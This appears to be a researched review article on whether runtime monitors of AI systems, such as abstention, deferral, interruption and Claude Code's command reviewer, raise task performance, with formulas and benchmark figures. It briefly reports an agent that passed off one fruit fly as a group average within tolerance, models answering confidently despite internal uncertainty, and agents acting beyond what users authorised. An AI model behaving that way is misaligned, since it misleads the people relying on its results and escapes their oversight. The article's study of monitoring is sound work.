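# Does runtime monitoring of AI systems improve task performance? The evidence

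## What a runtime monitor is and what counts as an improvement

A runtime monitor is a component that checks an AI system's inputs, internal signals, outputs or actions while the system is operating, and can trigger an intervention when something looks wrong. The intervention may be a warning, a block, a retry, a handover or a full stop. The idea comes from dependability engineering, the field concerned with keeping critical machines safe when a part fails. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual standard for success, which is that a good monitor raises safety without lowering availability, the system's ability to do its job. Most of the difficulty is in preserving availability.

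Monitors differ in what they check. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle fall within the conditions the software was designed for. The second flags images whose brightness or similar properties lie far outside the training data. The third looks for signs of an actual error by comparing values inside the neural network with those from correct detections.

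Testing before release estimates how often a system will fail under conditions that the testers control, but it cannot change the outcome of any particular case after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, say that such tests also miss much of the variety of real use. They use "monitoring" for any measurement after deployment, including field studies and incident counts. Runtime monitoring is narrower, because the monitor must be able to change the outcome of the case it is checking.

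Someone who reads the logs after a run can correct a result, but it is too late to recall a message or restore a deleted database. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe an agent (an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions) that was asked to average the movements of a group of fruit flies. It used one fly to stand for the whole group, and its figures happened to fall within the permitted tolerance. Researchers noticed only when they read the logs.

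Three examples give an idea of the range:

- **A vehicle.** Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm before it proceeds.
- **A clinic.** Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, ran five extra models alongside a commercial program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The fewer of the five that agree with the program, the less the radiologist should rely on it for that scan.
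- **A coding agent.** Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews the agent's riskier commands before they run, and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised.

### Interventions and the price of a false alarm

A warning leaves the decision with whoever receives it. A false alarm takes some attention, and many of them lead to alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to later alerts. Warnings can also make software agents perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) let an agent's action go ahead but added a message that failure looked likely. With one model, success on a question-answering benchmark fell from 64 percent to about 35 percent, counting both true and false alarms.

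Abstention means that the system declines to answer or act, so a false alarm discards a result that would have been right. Deferral is abstention in which the case passes to a person or another system. A correct result may then still be used, but deferral takes someone's time and adds a delay, which can matter a good deal. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in San Francisco during which its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day. Requests for confirmation piled up, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

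The fallback is whatever handles a case after the monitor takes it away from the AI system, such as a doctor, a simpler program or a slower way of driving. A false alarm lowers performance by the difference between what the AI system would have achieved and what the fallback achieves. Designers also can't assume that a safe fallback is always available. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the controller adjusts a robot's normal course so that a safe recovery remains possible, which slightly restricts the robot even when no alarm sounds.

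Blocking an action by mistake does less harm if the system can find another route. In Claude Code, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and tries something else, so a false alarm usually results in what Anthropic calls "a single retry". With undoing and retrying, the monitor restores the state before the last action and lets the agent choose again. A false alarm then discards a correct step and the computing time spent on it, and the method works only where actions can be reversed.

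If a monitor stops the system, the task goes unfinished. Anthropic reports that its reviewing model wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If every block ended the session and the errors were independent, a run of 200 harmless checked actions would have about a 55 percent chance of being stopped by mistake. Claude Code therefore stops the agent and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If no user is present, it ends the process. Stopping may also be dangerous, as with a car in traffic or an aircraft in flight.

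### Why most flags can be false

The detection rate is the share of real failures that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. Precision, the share of flags that point to a real failure, depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, which is how often failures occur before any monitoring.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1 percent. A monitor catches 9 of the 10, so its detection rate is 90 percent. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,990 actions, which makes about 100 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 9 out of about 109, or 8 percent. If 1,000 of the actions had been dangerous, the same monitor would have produced 900 true flags and 90 false ones, and its precision would have been 91 percent.

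*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful conduct, gives the general rule. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A detector's precision depends heavily on how many runs fail, so a benchmark score can mislead if failures are less common in actual use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for a detector of failing agents, but 87 percent of the runs in that test had failed. With a detection rate of 63 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, precision would be 0.25 if one run in twenty failed, and 0.06 if one in a hundred did.

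Another common score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen sound case. It does not depend on the base rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 gave about twelve false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2 percent of cases.

The relevant base rate is how often the AI system makes mistakes, which may differ greatly from how often the disease or attack it looks for occurs. Fang and colleagues modelled a setting in which 5 percent of patients had a brain bleed. When the program reported a bleed, it was often wrong, and the possible relative gain in accuracy from their monitor was 38 percent, with false alarms of 0.14 percent. When the program reported no bleed, it was right 98 percent of the time, and the possible gain was 0.41 percent, with false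 alarms of 1.4 percent. Both gains assume that the radiologist corrects the errors the monitor flags.

### Four results that all pass for improvement

Researchers and companies report at least four different things when they write that a monitor improved a system.

**Higher selective accuracy.** Coverage is the share of cases the AI system handles itself, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on only the cases it chose to answer. A system can raise selective accuracy by giving up some coverage. The table shows two examples. The upper pair comes from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), in which two language models answered the same factual questions. The lower pair comes from Gurram's *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), in which one agent attempted 600 tasks with and without a monitor. The monitor abstained after repeated tool errors, or when an answer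 contained a number that no tool had returned.

| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini agent, no monitor | 46.3% | 53.7% | 0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini agent, with monitor | 34.5% | 32.0% | 33.5% | 51.9% |

In each pair, the system that abstains more has higher selective accuracy but gives fewer right answers. Only the lower pair isolates the effect of a monitor, because the two OpenAI models also differ in other ways.

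Fewer wrong answers are weak evidence of a good monitor, because abstaining at random also reduces them. Gurram calculates that random abstention at the same coverage would have reduced the agent's wrong answers to 35.7 percent, so most of the fall to 32.0 percent came from answering less. A language model judged those answers. When a stricter program checked the tool calls themselves on 475 of the tasks, the agent got 144 right alone and 41 with the monitor. Selective accuracy also fell under this check, from 30 to 14 percent, though some of the gap reflects ordinary variation between runs.

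**Higher end-to-end success** means that a larger share of all cases end well, including those that the system abstained on, deferred or had interrupted. That share equals the "right" column above only if nobody handles the unanswered cases. A fallback that solved a little over a third of the tasks it received would have made up for the loss in the lower pair, and about 4 percent would have been enough in the upper pair. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how companies qualify agents for use, similarly points out that reports giving only a deferral rate don't show what happened to the deferred cases.

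For agents, Vasudev and colleagues measure end-to-end success by running the same tasks with and without the monitor. The recovery rate is the share of otherwise failing runs that succeed with the monitor on. The disruption rate is the share of otherwise successful runs that fail with the monitor on. When most runs would succeed anyway, even a low disruption rate can outweigh a high recovery rate, because it applies to more runs. Their detector had an overall AUROC of 0.94, yet using it cut the success rate from 64 to about 35 percent.

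A monitor may save money without solving any extra tasks. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a monitor on a small coding agent saved 34 percent of the tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes and that users pay for. The precision of the agent's output rose from 18.3 to 21.6 percent. The false alarm rate was 13.6 percent, so if the monitor cuts off the runs it flags, about one in seven of the runs that would have reached a correct solution is lost.

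Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that team and enterprise customers who use the automatic reviewer ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). Most of them would otherwise approve commands by hand, so the figure compares two kinds of oversight. Customers also chose whether to use the reviewer, and those who did may already have been more productive.

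**Trust that matches reliability.** A monitor can help without changing the AI system's output if it leads people to rely on that output more when it is right and less when it is wrong. The brain-scan study shows that a useful signal exists. By its counts, the commercial program was wrong in about 20 percent of all 2,919 scans, in 35 percent of those where at least one of the five extra models disagreed, and in 8.5 percent of those where all five agreed. Only an experiment with radiologists can show whether they would adjust their reliance on the program accordingly. On 138 scans, all six models were wrong together, so their agreement would have increased trust in a wrong result.

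### Monitoring an AI and monitoring by an AI

Hospitals also use AI systems to monitor patients. A sepsis alarm, for instance, follows patients' records and alerts a nurse or doctor when it predicts this life-threatening reaction to infection. Such a system can run without anything monitoring the AI itself. The brain-scan study includes both kinds of monitoring, because the commercial program looks for bleeding in patients and the five extra models look for mistakes in the program.

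A trial of a sepsis alarm therefore provides evidence about alarms and the people who receive them, but it cannot show whether a monitor can catch an AI system's errors. A doctor interrupted by an alert has to decide whether to act on it, often while other work waits and knowing that earlier alerts were false. This is true whether the alert concerns a patient or a piece of software.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

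Mathematical theory gives the conditions under which a monitor can raise success, provided the rates used in the calculation are correct. Benchmarks of systems that may decline to answer measure how well a signal separates good answers from bad ones, usually without a fallback. Researchers measure an intervention's effect on a task by running the same software agent or robot with and without the monitor. These experiments measure recovery and disruption rates directly, at the failure rate of the chosen tasks.

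Experiments with people test whether a warning leads to a better decision, and hospital trials test whether it still does so on a busy ward and whether it benefits patients. Crash statistics and accident investigations cover failures too rare or too dangerous to stage, but the vehicles and drivers they compare tend to differ in more than the monitor. Operating records from deployed language models show how many alarms occur in practice, but they seldom show what a blocked action would have done. Guerin and colleagues caution that any such result holds for one monitor on one model in one setting, and that a similar result is not guaranteed if any of these changes.

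## The theory of when a monitor raises performance

### When to decline an answer

The simplest system to analyse can only answer or abstain. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gave the best rule for it. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1, and an abstention cost c, an amount between 0 and 1. If the system's best answer has probability P of being right, answering costs 1 − P on average, because the answer is wrong that often. Abstaining costs c whatever the answer would have been. Answering is therefore no dearer than abstaining when 1 − P is at most c, which gives Chow's rule:

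answer only if P ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.2, five abstentions carry the same penalty as one error, so the system should answer only if its answer is at least 80 percent likely to be right.

A monitor can apply this rule without knowing P exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. Some errors are worse than others, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of the rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering is at least c. If one kind of error has a loss of 10 instead of 1, a 3 percent chance of it adds 0.3 to the expected loss, which is enough to justify abstaining at c = 0.2.

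Whether a monitor helps depends heavily on c. If only end-to-end success counts and nobody picks up the unanswered cases, an abstention is as bad as an error, so c = 1 and the system should always answer. Gurram's tool-using agent is an intermediate case. Given the shares of wrong and missing answers in the previous section's table, its monitor lowers the total loss if 0.320 + 0.335c is less than 0.537, which holds for c below about 0.65. Abstaining at random on the same number of tasks would lower the loss for any c below 0.54.

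Many operators can't assign a numerical penalty to an abstention. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative in which the operator sets a maximum error rate for the answered cases, and the system answers as many cases as it can within that limit.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system abstains at each confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold drops from 80 to 79 percent, and the system now answers an extra 1 percent of all cases. Each of those answers has a 20 to 21 percent chance of being wrong, so the overall error rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up these steps gives the total error rate without anyone having to mark the answers. This requires accurate probabilities. A system that reports 90 percent confidence but is right 60 percent of the time will answer many questions it should have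 abstained from.

### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold gives a level of coverage and a selective risk, which is 1 minus selective accuracy. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learning system can guarantee. At one end of the curve the system answers every case, and at the other it answers as many as it can without ever making an error.

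Their theory assumes that the input determines the right answer and that the correct rule is among the learner's candidates. The learner keeps every candidate that fits all of its training examples, and answers a new case only if they all agree. One of them is the correct rule, so a unanimous answer must be right. With a finite number of candidates, the guaranteed upper limit on how often the learner abstains shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, and no other strategy that rules out errors can achieve higher coverage.

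With infinitely many candidates, the guarantee can fail completely. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or a flat plane, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct data on which a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on everything. They also prove that coverage can be high on easier data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extended the theory to noisy data. It shows that a learner can match the best available rule on the cases it answers while abstaining on a share of cases that shrinks as training data grow, though the best available rule may make errors.

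The five extra models in the brain-scan study also use agreement as a signal, but without this guarantee, because all five could be wrong.

The accuracy gain from abstention also has a ceiling. A perfect monitor would remove all the wrong answers before removing any right ones. For a system that is right on a share *a* of all cases, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the best possible selective accuracy as *a* divided by coverage, or 100 percent once coverage is down to *a*. A system that is right 80 percent of the time can reach at most 88.9 percent by abstaining on a tenth of its cases. Abstention never increases the number of right answers. Gurram's agent, with 46.3 percent accuracy before abstention and 66.5 percent coverage, had a ceiling of 69.6 percent. It reached 51.9 percent, about a quarter of the way from no improvement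 to a perfect monitor.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources:

- cases whose answer is uncertain even with perfect use of the input
- a model too weak to learn the best rule
- confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order
- chance variation in a small test sample
- practical faults, including a change in the data after training

Calibration, a popular remedy, does little to improve the ordering of cases. It adjusts confidence scores to match observed accuracy, for example by lowering 95 percent to 80. If the order of the cases stays the same, the system gives up the same cases at each level of coverage, and the curve does not change. In one set of experiments, only methods that used more information about each case, and so could reorder the cases, improved the ordering much. Calibration is still useful for Chow's rule because it shows which point on the existing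 curve corresponds to a probability of 1 − c.

### Handing cases to a fallback

Deferral, unlike plain abstention, can add right answers. The unflagged cases come out as before, so any change must come from the flagged ones:

change in accuracy = share flagged × (fallback's accuracy on flagged cases − AI's accuracy on those same cases)

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, prove this identity. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 1,000 cases, and the AI system would have been right on 100 of the flagged cases. A fallback that gets 140 of them right adds 40 right answers, or 4 percentage points. A fallback that gets 100 right adds nothing, even though the AI system would have been wrong on half of the flagged cases. The gain depends on the fallback's accuracy on flagged cases, which are often harder than ordinary ones.

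The AI's accuracy on flagged cases is 1 minus the monitor's precision. If the precision is 8 percent, as in the first example of the previous section, the fallback must be right on more than 92 percent of flagged cases to raise performance.

The best rule is to defer a case when the expert is more likely than the AI system to get it right. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) credits this rule to the researchers Mozannar and Sontag. It is Chow's rule with c replaced by the expert's chance of being wrong on that case. For example, an AI system that is only 55 percent sure should keep a case if the expert would get it right half the time. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) compared systems that learned when to defer from their fallback's record with systems that learned only when to decline. Those that learned from the fallback's record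 were more accurate at every deferral rate, and they deferred more cases from the groups on which the fallback was reliable.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one artificial and four real datasets. On a set of small photographs, people were 26.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on the roughly 10 percent of cases deferred to them, which raises overall accuracy by about 2.7 points. Giving people every case would have raised it by 1.9 points, so the combination was more accurate than either alone. For hate speech detection, the gains were about 3.0 points from deferring some cases and 1.9 from deferring all of them. For galaxy images, the model was more accurate than the people. Deferring more than about 30 percent of those cases lowered accuracy, and deferring fewer had no statistically significant effect.

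The identity applies to any group of cases, and an average can hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, at 80 percent coverage, the people were 26.2 points more accurate than the model on deferred cases from male patients. For female patients, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. Operators can check such differences only if they record what the AI system would have answered on the cases it deferred.

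If the fallback gives the same wrong answers as the AI system, the difference in the identity is zero, however good the monitor is. This is a concern when one model checks another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two cheap models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that grade texts against written criteria and could pass uncertain verdicts to a language model. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the errors had been independent.

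Their essay-grading test shows how little a monitor can achieve in that situation. One version of the Decider was right on 47.1 percent of verdicts, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on only 9.4 percent of the rest. A perfect monitor, flagging every error and nothing else, would therefore have raised accuracy by 5 points, to about 52 percent. Across nine test sets, deferring to a fast, low-priced language model beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. But on most of the test sets, the combination matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

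Deferring more cases does not reliably help either. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) varied the share of cases that one model passed to the next. For three kinds of error, accuracy was highest when the first model passed on 20 to 30 percent of cases, then fell. For another kind, every amount of deferral lowered accuracy. The peak accuracies are probably slightly too high, because the paper used the same cases to choose the settings and measure the results. Shared mistakes may also be a growing problem, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

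### Interrupting a task that is under way

With a task of many steps, an interruption changes what the agent does next, so it can rescue a run or ruin it. Vasudev and colleagues weigh the two effects against each other. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without a monitor, r the recovery rate and d the disruption rate (in the previous section's formula for precision, d was the detection rate). The monitor turns a share p × r of all tasks from failures into successes. It turns (1 − p) × d of them from successes into failures. So:

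change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Setting this above zero and solving for p gives the condition for a gain:

p > d / (r + d)

With a recovery rate of 25 percent and a disruption rate of 10 percent, the threshold is a failure rate of 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29 percent. If 30 percent of tasks would fail without the monitor, it recovers 7.5 percent of all tasks and disrupts 7 percent, a gain of 0.5 percentage points. If 10 percent would fail, it recovers 2.5 percent and disrupts 9 percent, a loss of 6.5 percentage points.

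Both rates combine the accuracy of the monitor with the effect of the intervention. Provided that only an alarm can change a run, the recovery rate is the detection rate times u, the chance that an interruption rescues a failing run. The disruption rate is the false alarm rate times v, the chance that an interruption ruins a sound one. The condition then becomes a minimum precision:

precision > v / (u + v)

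An interruption that rescues 20 percent of failing runs and ruins 40 percent of sound ones needs a precision above 67 percent to raise the success rate. If it ruined only 5 percent of sound runs, a precision above 20 percent would be enough. Designers can therefore make a mediocre detector worthwhile by making false alarms less harmful. Abstention with no fallback rescues no failing runs (u = 0) and ruins every sound run it stops (v = 1), so it can never raise the success rate, because precision would have to exceed 100 percent.

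### What happens as the agent improves

If r and d stay the same, a monitor that helps a weak agent will harm a strong one. The table uses the rates from the example above.

| Success without monitor | Change with monitor | Success with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +7.5 points | 57.5% |
| 70% | +0.5 points | 70.5% |
| 80% | −3.0 points | 77.0% |
| 90% | −6.5 points | 83.5% |
| 100% | −10.0 points | 90.0% |

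The monitored system still improves as the agent does, so an operator who only looks at its results over time may not notice that the agent would now do better without the monitor. The monitored system can never succeed on more than 90 percent of tasks, because the monitor ruins a tenth of the runs that would have succeeded.

This argument depends on r and d staying fixed. The formula for the change in success is a way of counting, and always holds for the runs that produced the three rates. It becomes a prediction only when someone carries r and d over to another agent or another set of tasks. The rates that Vasudev and colleagues report for a single monitor vary a good deal:

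| Agent and tasks | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Failure rate needed for a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, questions and assistant tasks | 25% | 15% | 37% |
| Qwen-3-8B, questions and assistant tasks | 17% | 22% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, questions and assistant tasks | 12% | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen-3-8B, simulated household tasks | 12% | 56% | 82% |

The exact figures deserve little weight. The GLM-4.7 row is based on 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which should mean a clear gain, but the main results in the same paper show no gain for that agent on either benchmark. The household figures come from a 50-task trial in which the agent completed about five tasks without help, so there were very few successes to disrupt. Still, a single threshold could fit all four rows only if the rates were badly wrong.

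Chance makes the rates even harder to carry over, because an agent often gets different results when it runs the same task twice. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that always picking the better of two complete runs would raise Qwen-3-8B's success on a question-answering benchmark from 57 to 68 percent. This means that on 11 percent of all tasks, the first run fails and the second succeeds. If the two runs are equally good on average, the reverse happens on another 11 percent. Treating the second run as the monitored one would therefore give a recovery rate of 26 percent (11 of the 43 percent that first failed) and a disruption rate of 19 percent (11 of the 57 percent that first succeeded), even though neither run had a monitor.

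At that agent's failure rate of 43 percent, the chance recoveries and disruptions cancel out. The same two rates, applied to an agent that fails 10 percent of the time, predict a loss of about 15 points from a monitor that does nothing. A trial meant to predict results for other agents therefore also needs repeated runs without the monitor, to show how much of r and d is due to chance.

It isn't clear how the true values of r and d change as agents improve. The remaining failures may be harder to rescue, which would lower r. A better agent may also recognize that a warning is mistaken and carry on, which would lower d. In the example, with r still at 25 percent, a monitor on an agent that fails 10 percent of the time would do no harm if d fell from 10 percent to below 2.8 percent. An operator has to measure both rates again whenever the agent changes.

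### Money and time

So far every success has counted the same, and the monitor has cost nothing to run. In practice, one prevented failure may be worth many false alarms. A monitor pays for itself when:

failures caught × loss avoided per catch > false alarms × cost of each + running cost

The same agent, with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, could instead have a monitor that misses 17 percent of them and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, the same share as Claude Code's reviewer. This monitor would catch about 8 dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones. For it to raise performance, each catch must be worth more than about five false blocks plus an eighth of the cost of running the monitor.

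That amount in dollars depends mostly on the intervention. If each check costs one cent, the monitor costs $100 to run. If retrying after a false block costs ten cents, the 40 false blocks add $4, and each catch needs to save about $13. If each false block instead takes five minutes of an engineer's time, which costs $6, the total is $340 and each catch needs to save about $41. Checks also add delay. One extra second per check adds up to almost three hours over 10,000 actions, which matters if somebody is waiting for the result.

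The loss avoided per catch is also smaller than the damage a dangerous action could do, because some such actions would have had no consequences and someone would have noticed and reversed others in time.

Most monitors have an adjustable threshold, and the same gains and losses determine where to set it. The US National Academies give an example from medical screening in which 10 percent of people have a disease, finding a case gains 0.5 years of life and a false alarm loses 0.05 years. Making the test more sensitive raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The best setting is where the increase in the detection rate, divided by the increase in the false alarm rate, has fallen to (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.5), or 0.9. If only 1 percent had the disease, this ratio would be 9.9, so the test should flag far fewer people.

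The operator should therefore raise the alarm threshold when an AI agent starts to fail less often. In the extreme case, the monitor never fires and its only effect is its running cost.

A monitor can also save money by stopping failing runs early. If the monitor in *Learn then Bet* ends every run it flags, the agent uses 34 percent fewer tokens but loses about one correct solution in seven, so it uses about 24 percent fewer tokens for each task it solves. That suits a company with more tasks than it can afford to run. If 18.3 percent of attempts succeed without the monitor, using it loses one correct solution in every 40 attempts and saves as many tokens as almost 14 average attempts use. The monitor is therefore worth using only when a solution is worth less than about 14 times the average token cost of an attempt.

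### Rare and very large losses

The calculation becomes much less certain when a few failures are far worse than the rest. The agent in the earlier example had about 8 catches per 10,000 actions. If a typical catch saves $50 but one in a thousand prevents a $1 million loss, the ordinary catches are worth about $400 per 10,000 actions. The rare catches are worth about $8,300 on average, or 95 percent of the total, although one happens only about once in 1.2 million actions.

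If the false alarms and running costs come to $2,000, this monitor easily pays for itself. If the large loss were ten times rarer, the benefit would be about $1,250 and the monitor would lose money. An operator could hardly tell from its own records which case it was in. In either case, after 100,000 actions and about 83 catches, it would most likely have seen no large loss prevented. The true share of catches that prevent a large loss could still be as high as 3.6 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range), which would make the average catch worth about $36,000 instead of $50.

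Testers measure the miss rate mostly on common failures, because there are more of them to collect, so it may overstate or understate how often the monitor misses rare ones. False alarms can also cause rare but very serious harm, for example if an unnecessary stop leaves a car in the path of a truck. An operator that could not survive a rare, very large loss may still reasonably pay for a monitor that loses money on average, as people do when they buy insurance.

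## Benchmark studies of systems that may decline to answer

Most studies of abstention can be done offline. Researchers run a model once on test cases with known answers and save each answer with a confidence score. They then drop the least confident tenth of the cases, then the least confident fifth, and so on, calculating the accuracy on the remaining cases each time. This gives the selective accuracy at each level of coverage, which is the risk-coverage curve described in the previous section.

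These benchmark studies take few resources and let researchers compare many signals on the same answers. They usually include no fallback for when the system declines to answer, so they do not measure end-to-end success.

In a common variation for language models, the model may reply "I don't know", so in effect it monitors itself. Researchers count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This setup is closer to everyday use, but it does not record how the model would have answered the questions it declined.

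### Where the confidence score comes from

The score that takes the least computation is the probability that the model assigns to its own output. An image classifier produces a probability for every possible label, and the largest one is the score. A language model produces a probability for each token it writes, and multiplying these gives a score for the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of 0.68. Long answers tend to get low scores just because they are long. Answers that the model could phrase in several ways also tend to get low scores, because the probability is split among the phrasings.

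Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and group the replies that mean the same thing. The score is the share of replies in the largest group. Adam Kalai and his co-authors at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. A monitor that checks for agreement would have flagged them. When they asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", every reply was 2 or 3, both wrong. At least half the replies therefore agreed on a wrong answer, which would give it a fairly high score. Each extra sample also requires more computation.

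A trained probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal values as input. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the internal values as it finishes each answer, and mark the answer right or wrong. The probe learns which patterns of values go with wrong answers and can then score new answers with very little computation. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial online model usually don't have.

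Such a signal may exist even when it doesn't show in the model's text. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still try to answer the unsolvable ones. Anthropic likewise found a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure.

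A monitor can also score an input by its distance from the training data. It stores the internal values that the training examples produced, measures how far a new input's values are from the nearest stored ones, and flags the input if that distance exceeds a set limit. This score depends only on the input, so it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Someone who sees only the finished answer has to judge it by its wording, which is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. The wording predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged ones 40 percent. These figures imply that about 44 percent of all answers were wrong. Dropping every hedged answer would remove about 17 percent of the answers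 and lower the error rate among the rest by only four points, to 40 percent. A perfect monitor that dropped the same number of answers would lower it to about 33 percent.

### Factual questions and the reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring language models rewards guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a model that is 20 percent sure earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by replying "I don't know". Abstaining never scores better on average, however low the model's confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore also train them to guess.

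The same paper explains why models have so much to guess about. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

As a remedy, the paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. An answer with probability P of being right then earns on average:

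P − (1 − P) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when P is greater than t, so the best policy is Chow's rule from the previous section, with t in place of 1 − c. Testers can also give one model several targets and check whether it abstains more often as the target rises.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers at a single fixed rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health and software, which models answer without tools. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining is better whenever the chance of being right is below 50 percent.

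The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test first appeared, and the best scored 13. By early November 2026 the best score was 54, on a revised test from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy. The table uses figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for two of the leading models. The page gives Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score, and Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and rate of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. The other entries are calculated from these, with some rounding.

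| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Net score | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 93% |

Which model is better depends on what happens to the unanswered questions. If they stay unanswered, Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers. If a fallback gets more than about 35 percent of them right, Gemini 4 Carbon leads to more right answers overall and far fewer wrong ones. This assumes the fallback does equally well on the questions each model leaves unanswered.

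Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the right answers. A model that gets 90 percent of questions right and answers the rest wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100 percent, even though only 10 percent of its answers are wrong. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent while ranking second in accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in early November, 4 percent, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

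The test does not measure how many right answers a cautious model gives up, because it does not record what the model would have answered when it abstained. Comparing successive models gives a rough estimate. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, so the extra answers were wrong about as often as they were right, or slightly more often. The two models may also differ in other ways.

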